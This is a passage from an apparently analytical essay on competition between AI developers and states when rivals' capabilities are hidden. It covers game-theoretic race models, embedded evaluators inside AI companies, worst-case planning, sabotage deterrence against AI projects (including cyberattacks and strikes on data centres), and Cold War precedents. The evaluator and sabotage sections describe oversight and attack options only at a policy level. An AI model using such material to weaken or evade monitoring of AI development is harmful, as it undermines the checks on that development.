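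If the firms can see each other perfectly, the race has a ceiling, which is the point where a firm would stop even if its rival would stand still while it advanced, because the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

This reasoning fails when discovery is delayed. A firm that stops has to wait a random time for its rival to find out. Meanwhile, the rival keeps developing, which erodes the stopped firm's profit and prolongs the risk of disaster. Until it finds out, the rival can't tell whether the other firm is still racing or has already stopped.

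In their main numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1, the disaster risk is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, and racing forever is worth about 1.2 times. If news takes more than 15 time units to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which they do stop also remain. With an average delay of exactly 15, a firm that stops first has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will hear the news before a disaster. That chance is just enough to make stopping first as good as racing, because stopping together is worth so much more.

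When news arrives faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. But each firm would rather stop second, because the last to stop keeps slightly better technology. They may therefore pass the ceiling while each waits for the other. Fast detection limits this overshoot, since the firm that holds out gains only what it can develop before the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the average overshoot shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to the average delay. However, their guarantee applies only when news is very fast, which in this example means an average delay below about 0.05 time units.

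### How faster news can prevent a joint stop

Each firm may also worry that its rival is of a kind that will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", though a firm that simply doesn't believe in the danger would behave in the same way. Trust here means the probability that the rival is willing to stop. It has three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that never stops, because stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
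- With intermediate trust, willing firms may stop together immediately, or they may race forever. Neither dares to stop first.
- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. This limits the chance that two willing firms race forever.

In the high-trust zone, the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever is at most (threshold odds ÷ actual odds)². The actual odds are each firm's odds that its rival is willing to stop, and the threshold odds are those at which the high-trust zone begins. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is willing, and news of a rival's speeding up takes one time unit on average to arrive, the chance is at most 1.5%.

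Faster news of a rival's stop always makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it can ruin a plan to stop together on an agreed date. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped must keep racing for a long time at serious risk, so it is better off stopping on schedule. Faster news makes the wait shorter and less risky, so each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and the plan fails.

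Suppose trust is about 8%. As news speeds up, the outcome changes twice:

| Average delay | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 time units | Willing firms stop together, or nobody ever stops |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Nobody ever stops |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, so racing forever becomes less likely |

Shortening the delay in discovering a rival's speeding up from three time units to one would therefore remove the only good outcome. Even instant discovery would guarantee only that two willing firms race forever at most about 30% of the time, because trust is still so low.

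In this example, faster news does this kind of harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. These figures are low because disaster is so likely that a firm will gamble on an untrustworthy rival. With instant news, the high zone starts at about 5% trust when the disaster risk is 1, but about 13% when it is 0.6. Nobody knows where real AI companies fall, so the example is a reason to watch for the effect, not a general argument against transparency.

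Permanent stopping poorly describes what AI developers do. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, for example, lasted less than two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds when firms can resume. Threats to resume could sustain either longer races or an earlier stop.

The stopping model also assumes that existing technology becomes safe once development ends. If it stays dangerous, stopping removes only the additional risk from going further. A severe but constant risk would then give firms no reason to stop, because they would face it either way. A higher level of risk could even prolong the race, since firms that expect disaster anyway have less to lose by continuing. The reverse is true in the pacing model, where existing capabilities also remain dangerous during a pause but safety research eventually catches up with them.

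### Putting evaluators inside companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag in the pacing model by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an "embedded" evaluator such as METR that works inside the company. Amodei gave a similar reason when committing Anthropic to host embedded evaluators in September 2026. The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), describes employee-like access as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compares the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

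In the worked example, if evaluators cut the lag from six time units to three, pacing would become sustainable at a risk of 0.07 but not at 0.04, where a company would race even under constant observation.

How much evaluators shorten the lag depends on how soon they tell the rival. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating concerns. If a report takes a month to write, a company that starts racing just after the evaluators finish collecting evidence could go four months before the next report reveals it. Claude Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners 42 days after staff first had access, so a rival might learn more quickly from an ordinary launch. Quarterly reports would help most against a company that keeps its best models to itself for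 longer. An immediate alert when a company exceeds an agreed speed would help much more than quarterly reports.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They are mainly examining alignment and safeguards, not how fast OpenAI is advancing. METR's first task, for example, is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. A rival could read an excellent report on that run without learning whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace.

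The assessments are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months. A company that wanted to race could wait until the evaluators had left, or speed up work on a project outside their agreed access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to do this voluntarily.

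Redactions do little to stop a rival from learning a company's pace if they leave the evaluator's conclusion intact. METR could publish its estimate of Anthropic's pace despite the company's redactions, and a rival that trusts METR needs little more than that. OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them from Apollo Research, let the company request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

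The more a company redacts, the more its rivals have to rely on the evaluator's word. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, has too few staff, and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself acknowledged that, in its four-company pilot, it chose which redactions to challenge partly based on its need for good working relationships with companies. That doesn't mean its findings were wrong, but a rival deciding whether to slow down might reasonably want an evaluator that it helped choose.

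METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw silently, which is more damaging because it removes the warning when a rival most needs it. A company that planned to race could have left, and its rivals would have learned nothing until they saw its next models. If withdrawal were public, rivals could be warned within a day.

A public withdrawal would still be hard to interpret. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is secretly racing. If racing companies withdraw half the time and others withdraw 5% of the time, a withdrawal should raise the rival's estimate to about 53%. That is a good reason to ask questions but a weak reason to start a race that may never end. An agreement could reduce the ambiguity by requiring a company that withdraws to admit a replacement evaluator before it continues training.

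Companies also fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to competitors. METR has worked with four frontier developers, and an evaluator who has seen one company's best methods will still know them when visiting another. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger security controls. OpenAI's rules include a secure environment at its offices, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

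In the pacing model, leaked methods would make a secret lead less durable, which reduces the reward for cheating. But they would also let rivals advance faster, and a company that expected this might refuse to host evaluators. It would be safest for evaluators to report only whether development had stayed within the agreed speed, since this is what a rival needs to know and it reveals very little about how the company works.

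Such a report would be hardest to arrange between states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the US and China, but a government would have to let outsiders into projects that it may not acknowledge. Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). One advanced developer outside the arrangement could undo it, because the risk in the pacing model depends on whoever is furthest ahead.

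## How assuming the worst leads to racing

The competitors in the race models weigh each possibility by its probability. A frightened competitor may make a worst-case assumption instead, and act as if its rival's hidden capability were at the top of the range that the evidence allows. The argument that leads from there to a race goes like this:

1. The rival may have an unreleased AI that would give it a decisive advantage.
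2. Nobody outside can rule this out.
3. Underestimating the rival would cost more than overestimating it.
4. It is therefore prudent to plan for the strongest rival the evidence allows, which means racing.
5. The rival sees this response, cannot tell that fear is behind it, and does the same.

Two competitors that both want to pace could end up racing if each assumes the worst about the other, even when neither is hiding anything. It is easy to argue that a rival may be hiding something, but much harder to argue that this possibility justifies racing.

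### Could a rival be hiding a decisive lead?

In early 2026, the gap between Anthropic's internal and public AI capabilities was the largest on record, big enough to change which of two close competitors was ahead. Calling a lead decisive is a much stronger claim, because it means the leader could dominate everyone else.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how a lead could grow that large. A state whose AI speeds up AI research might reach superintelligence before others could respond. Some analysts worry that it could then find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. The fear therefore depends more on how fast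 AI is expected to improve than on what a rival probably has today.

Nobody can rule out a rival's hidden lead in AI by counting its equipment, as they might with missiles or aircraft. The number of chips a rival has puts only a rough upper limit on its capabilities, and even that limit fails if the rival has stolen a model it could not have trained. A government may not know which of its secrets a rival already has. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023.

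However, "we can't rule it out" is true of a great many dangers, whether they are likely or not. Worst-case planning therefore ignores most of the evidence that outsiders have about a rival. In the earlier example, a company lowered its estimate of the chance that its rival had a next-generation model from 20% to 12% after a quarter without a striking result. A planner who asks only whether the possibility remains would learn nothing from that quarter, because 12% is still more than zero.

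### What it costs to guess wrong

According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American intelligence analysts assessing the Soviet Union believed that underestimating the most threatening case could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance.

A simple calculation shows why assuming the worst about a rival can persuade a company to race. Suppose the company thinks it would lose 100 units of value if it were unprepared for a rival's decisive lead, and that racing would fully prevent this loss but cause a loss of 5. It should then race if it sees more than a 5% chance that the rival has such a lead. Outsiders can rarely put the chance that low. But if the loss from racing is really 30, once the company counts the risk of accidents and the rival's reaction, it should race only if it sees more than a 30% chance.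 The decision depends at least as much on which losses from racing the company counts as on what it believes about its rival.

Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that when states decide whether to arm, they tend to overlook the lost benefits of cooperation and the added danger of needless arms races and wars, which matter more than the price of the weapons. He cites a 1903 memo in which the British army considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned that both countries could save their money by building nothing.

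The harm from a mistake also depends on how quickly a competitor can recover. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait for clear evidence. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the US had that time, even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Similarly, an AI company has time to wait if it could catch up within a few months of discovering a rival's lead. If the rival's hidden models are speeding up its research, catching up may take much longer, and waiting becomes more dangerous.

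Even when underestimating does much more harm than overestimating, planning for the top of the range is usually a mistake. For example, if a rival's hidden gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points, and each point of underestimation does four times as much harm as each point of overestimation, the best figure to plan for is 16 points, which has a four-in-five chance of being high enough. Planning for 20 would be right only if overestimating did no harm.

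### Why official estimates tend to run high

Garthoff found that nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was a decision for policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case. From 1946 to 1952, analysts repeatedly estimated what the Soviet Union could do in a war, usually one and a half to two years ahead. As each date approached, they postponed it, so they were never proved wrong. The most famous exaggeration was the later "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

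American analysts also made errors in the other direction, such as substantially underestimating the number of Soviet soldiers in the early 1950s. An agency that habitually assumes the worst can still be surprised, because it may be wrong about which threat to worry about.

Officials may also be too sure of themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly at military colleges in Europe and North America. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives, putting too much faith in claims that turned out to be false. Friedman suggests this could help explain why governments exaggerate threats.

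These were quick survey answers, whereas many more people work on a formal intelligence estimate. Friedman cites an earlier study of about 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found them underconfident. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, so agencies could correct some of the problem quickly.

Better estimates may not change the decision, though. A planner who thinks racing is worthwhile above a 5% chance of a hidden lead will race whether the estimate is 90% or 58%. That planner would have to reconsider the downsides of racing before deciding against it.

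There is little public evidence about how AI companies estimate their rivals' hidden capabilities, but the companies probably have similar reasons to guess high. An executive who misses a rival's breakthrough will get the blame, but if the company overestimates a rival and buys too many chips, it can use them for something else.

### How the fear spreads

Many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also blockade other countries and cut them off from their colonies. Similarly, an AI company that buys chips in case its rival is ahead could also use them to pull ahead itself.

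The dilemma gets worse when states assume that others can see their good intentions. At a Senate hearing in 1949, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would prove that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. An AI company can make the same mistake if it knows that it sped up out of fear but assumes that its rival did so out of ambition. Garthoff found that American analysts similarly almost never considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones.

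Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how a small doubt can be enough to start an arms race. Two players each decide whether to arm, and each knows only its own cost of arming, c. A player that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. A player that arms alone gains μ (a different quantity from the μ in the race model), and if neither arms, both get 0. If a player thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it should arm when:

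c < (1 − p)μ + pd

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.5, and each player's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A player whose cost is below 0.5 will arm whatever its rival does, and each player has a 6% chance of having a cost that low. All other players would prefer that nobody armed. But a 6% chance of facing an armed rival makes arming worthwhile for any player with a cost below about 1.0, which raises the chance that a player arms to 11%. That makes arming worthwhile up to a cost of 1.6, which raises the chance to 18%. After 13 rounds of this reasoning, every player arms.

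The spiral can stop if few players have a low cost of arming. If the chance of a cost below c is instead (c/9)², and the other numbers stay the same, only 0.3% of players arm regardless of their rival, and the reasoning stops when about 0.4% arm. Both sides can still arm if each firmly expects the other to, but a small doubt no longer forces them to. The spiral also needs doubt on both sides, so it cannot start if everyone knows one player's cost of arming.

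Nobody knows which version better describes AI development. A company that has plenty of chips and doesn't believe in the danger would see little downside to racing, and a few such companies could lead the others to race too.

Baliga and Sjöström also find that if players who would arm regardless are rare enough, exchanging messages beforehand can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even when nobody can enforce a promise. Peaceful players send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive, who want their rivals to stay unarmed. Moderately tough players send a hostile one, because they mainly want to know what the other side will do. Both sides stay unarmed after two hostile messages and arm after a mixed pair. After two friendly messages, peaceful players trust each other, since they rarely meet an aggressive one.

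Talk is less effective when rivals are unsure of each other's hidden capabilities than when they doubt each other's motives, as the players in the model do. Baliga and Sjöström note that talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. A company may sincerely promise to develop slowly from now on, but its rival still won't know how far ahead the company already is.

### When the rival looks level

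Assuming a stronger rival does not always mean taking more risks. An illustration uses the race model with public capabilities, except that one company now guesses wrongly about the other. With η again standing for enmity, the safety levels are:

leader's safety = lead/η, up to a maximum of 1

follower's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, deficit/η)

Let η be 0.5, and suppose that a company really leads by 0.3. If it knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it assumes that its rival is hiding something, its choice changes:

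| Capability the company assumes its rival is hiding | Where the company thinks it stands | Its safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 ahead | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 ahead | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 ahead | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Level | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 behind | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 behind | 0.5 |

Assuming the worst does the most harm when it makes the rival seem equally capable. A company that assumes its rival is hiding 0.25 in capability cuts its own safety from 0.6 to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster if it wins from 40% to 90%, even though it would also have won at 0.6. If it assumes the rival is hiding 1.0, it thinks the race is lost and keeps its safety at 0.5. Losing to a very careful rival is worth 0.5 to it, so it has no reason to win with less safety than that.

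The same mistake can make a follower more careful. A company that is really 0.3 behind chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it assumes that the leader is hiding another 0.25, it chooses 0.5 instead. If two competitors both assume the worst, the leader can therefore become less careful while the follower gives up on winning.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result from a model in which states either race or pause. In the model, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

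A competitor that thinks it can't win will ease off only if it finds losing bearable. At η = 1, a company that assumes its rival is hiding 1.0 of capability chooses no safety at all. AI Prospects warns that a state that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing an AI race might consider nuclear options. One would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the sea, where its electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone.

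### Reasons a worried competitor might not race

Hidden capabilities can also make rivals complacent. A company that sees only a competitor's modest products may think it has plenty of time. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Jervis also gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was so anxious to avoid an unnecessary conflict that it treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. Complacency makes a race less likely while it lasts. But a company that suddenly discovers a rival's large hidden lead may then trust no reassurance, so secrecy could produce a calm period followed by a more frantic race.

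Some competitors hold back because racing takes money and chips from other work. Jervis expects states with urgent problems at home to be less eager to arm. Cost restrains an AI company less, because it can sell what it builds in a race. A company that buys too many chips out of fear may recover much of the cost from customers, which is harder for a government with surplus missiles.

A worried competitor can often find out more before deciding whether to race. The company in the earlier example would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead, and can prevent this by giving up 5 to race. If it sees a 10% chance of such a lead, its expected loss is 10 if it does nothing and 5 if it races. If it can instead give up 1 for an inspection that reliably reveals the truth, its expected loss is only 1.5, because it then races only one time in ten. This works only if the result arrives in time and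 the rival allows the inspection. Jervis also recommends breaking a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

Limited precautions, such as better security, can also help. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising one is friendly. If the declining state partly contains the rising state, the rising state gains less by faking friendliness, so its friendly behaviour is more believable. An AI company could similarly protect its models from theft and keep some chips in reserve while it continues to pace its development.

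But a rival may mistake such precautions for racing. Montgomery (2006) finds in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely show good intentions only when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and neither type has the advantage. AI often doesn't meet the first condition, because defenders and attackers want the same hacking models, and chips held in reserve look the same as chips bought for a race.

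The worst case may also be losing control of AI, which would harm the winner too. If this outcome is bad enough, a cautious planner should slow down. A simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues shows how bad it has to be. Two evenly matched states compete, and racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5 on average. A state that races alone is sure to come first, but the risk of catastrophe lowers its average outcome to 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better if C is more than about 2.3.

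That holds only if the rival state is also pausing. If the rival is already racing, the 15% risk exists either way, and racing at least gives a state an even chance of winning. A planner who assumes the worst about both the technology and the rival may therefore still race.

The answer changes again if a second racer adds to the danger. If a joint race raised the risk to 25%, staying out would be better for a state that put C above 3.75. The contest would then resemble Chicken, in which a player that expects its opponent to press on does better to back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, contrast this with situations in which mutual fear escalates into conflict. Jervis explains that Chicken has its own danger because each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way. A company or state in that position might want its rivals to believe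 it has a hidden lead when it doesn't.

### Attacking a hidden programme

A state that fears a rival's programme can also try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could use secret tampering, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, successful deterrence would slow both sides down, unlike a race.

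Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, requires them to see how close their rivals are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that doing this reliably is harder than its proponents admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the limits on AI development are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project, which would make the threat less credible.

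Poor visibility causes the most trouble when a state expects to lose little by sabotaging its rival. Suppose the state would lose 100 if the rival completed a decisive AI, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. A missile strike with an expected loss of 40 from retaliation makes sense only if the state is at least 80% sure that the project exists. A secret cyberattack with an expected loss of 2 makes sense at 4%, but a state that attacked on such weak evidence would be wrong 24 times out of 25. Each attack the rival discovered would also give it a reason to hide its work better.

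Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study this problem for military programmes. If everyone can see a state investing in new weapons, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing and peace holds. If the state can hide its investment, it may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing. In a response on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake emphasises that the investment takes time to change the military balance, which gives the other side time to attack. Bas and Coe (2016) model a similar contest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes it as one side trying to master a technology while the other tries to deter it without racing itself.

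These models fit AI imperfectly. Destroying a weapons plant may set a rival back for years, but an AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the US or China would risk war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Better visibility might then provoke an attack, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model it keeps the peace by deterring a state from starting the programme.

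In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would stand by while a rival gained a permanent advantage. They hope that certain measures would make these threats more stable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would end sabotage, but it does not solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing.

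Stronger security could make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or tamper with, only the threat of physical attack would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. A state might then have to choose between ignoring a suspected programme and bombing it.

Openness also carries a risk, because a state that learns through inspections where a rival's chips are could bomb them. AI Prospects therefore recommends "structured transparency", in which states prove that they are keeping to agreed limits without revealing the details of their systems. This could reassure a rival about a state's declared projects, but a rival that assumes the worst will still worry about undeclared ones.

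## Earlier races against hidden programmes

Several times in the twentieth century, governments raced against weapons programmes they could not see. Historians have since learned much about those programmes from archives and former participants, so they can compare what a government feared with what its rival had. In some of the most determined races, the rival's programme was much weaker than the government believed.

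### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938, scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. The news alarmed physicists in the US, many of whom had recently fled Europe. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, the leading émigrés joined the American bomb project above all to get the bomb before Germany did.

The German programme stalled early. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* describes how a miscalculation in January 1941 led German scientists to rule out graphite, a cheap material that would have worked in a reactor. By the middle of that year, they doubted that any nuclear weapon was practical. They still had no reactor that could sustain a chain reaction when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans had built one in December 1942.

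The Allies knew little about the German atomic project except that Germany had uranium and wanted heavy water, another material for reactors. American officials believed that the project was well ahead of their own, according to Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence. By the summer of 1943, British scientists had learned that Germany would not get a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that these scientists made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

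The Americans found out for themselves through the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for signs of atomic research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind on reactors. This was eight months before the first American test, as the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later pointed out in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

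The bomb project continued regardless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 and later described why others stayed. According to *Rotblat Account*, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

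This account appeared four decades later, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the usual story of Rotblat's departure is too simple. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes him as saying that the project's target shifted gradually from Germany to Japan, and its aim from deterring an attack to striking first.

Fear of a hidden German programme therefore explains the project's start much better than its continuation. Later accounts may also exaggerate the fear. *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) accepts that the scientists who lobbied for the bomb were sincere, but adds that after Hiroshima the project's publicists played up the race because it made a good story and seemed to justify their work.

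### What Soviet leaders knew about the American bomb

American physicists began keeping their fission results secret around 1940, while the US was still neutral. This prevented German scientists from discovering their mistake about graphite by reading American journals. But the sudden absence of papers also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to the secret research.

In 1940, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In 1942, while serving as an army lieutenant, Flerov looked through some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

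The inference was good because Western physicists had previously published so much on the subject. Open publication had also informed the Soviet Union. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), written in February 1941, had already cited recent research, most of it published abroad, to argue for military work on atomic energy.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much by itself, as a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books points out. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. In October 1941, a spy had sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says nobody acted on the report because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved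 a small project in September 1942, after other intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb.

Soviet spies later got inside the American project, yet Soviet leaders still felt no urgency. In May 1945, with Germany defeated, Beria and the Soviet project's scientific head asked for about 400 more people for its main laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the US destroyed Hiroshima in August. By 1951, the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, including uranium miners. War shortages explain some of the delay, but Beria's distrust of the spies' reports probably mattered too, since an enemy could forge a secret report much more easily than a nuclear explosion.

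Telling Stalin about the bomb earlier would probably not have prevented the race. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, because he saw an American monopoly as the danger. Openness can reassure a rival only if the rival is wrong to think it is behind.

### The hydrogen bomb

The US then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. Houghton found that American experts considered 1953 the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

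The surprise made it easier to believe that the Soviet Union was also ahead on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The US had no information about the Soviet programme. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that supporters of an American hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviets might well be ahead, and prevailed over a government advisory committee that opposed the weapon. President Truman approved development in January 1950.

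Russian records later showed that the United States and the Soviet Union had about the same ideas for a hydrogen bomb in 1950. Soviet scientists then pursued an unworkable design until early 1954, although they successfully tested a different one in August 1953. Americans were right to fear a serious Soviet effort, even though the Soviets were not ahead. Truman's decision to pursue the bomb and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made that effort more urgent.

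### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the US. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In early 1959 he again claimed that the missiles were being mass-produced, and that June a CIA paper presented the claim as fact.

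The missile worked, but it was too cumbersome to deploy widely. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, write that the Soviet Union put it at only one operational location while developing better models. American analysts had little to go on except a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts that different agencies had made in 1960 for the number of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers:

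| Forecast by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Soviet Union had 4 ICBMs in 1961, while the US had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Even the lowest forecast was more than twelve times the Soviet total. A group from the armed services and intelligence agencies had come much closer in April 1960, when it concluded that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range, but that year's official forecasts stayed high.

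Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, provided better evidence. Its first fully successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, the U.S. State Department's secret estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

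By then, American intelligence had good coverage of just over half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. This was strong evidence against a large force, though it could not prove that none were hidden. If the Soviet Union had scattered ten bases at random across those areas, photographs of half the territory would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all ten, compared with a 1 in 2 chance of missing the base if there were only one.

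The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,000 American ICBMs by 1965, so at least 96% of them went into service after 1961. The government had presumably ordered some of them while it still believed in the gap. The September 1961 estimate also gave it a reason to keep building, with a forecast that the Soviet force would grow to between 75 and 125 launchers by mid-1963.

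But the US built far more than it needed to stay level. A later estimate published by the U.S. State Department put the Soviet force at 250 to 350 launchers in mid-1965, roughly a quarter to a third of the American force. In 1963, American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, although they doubted it would accept being inferior, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped to produce the American lead, which gave the Soviet Union its own reason to build.

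### Biological weapons after 1969

The US renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme anyway. Some of the work took place in closed cities that did not appear on most maps. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a laboratory in one Soviet city, Sverdlovsk, and killed dozens of people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the accident to 1982, but that is a mistake.)

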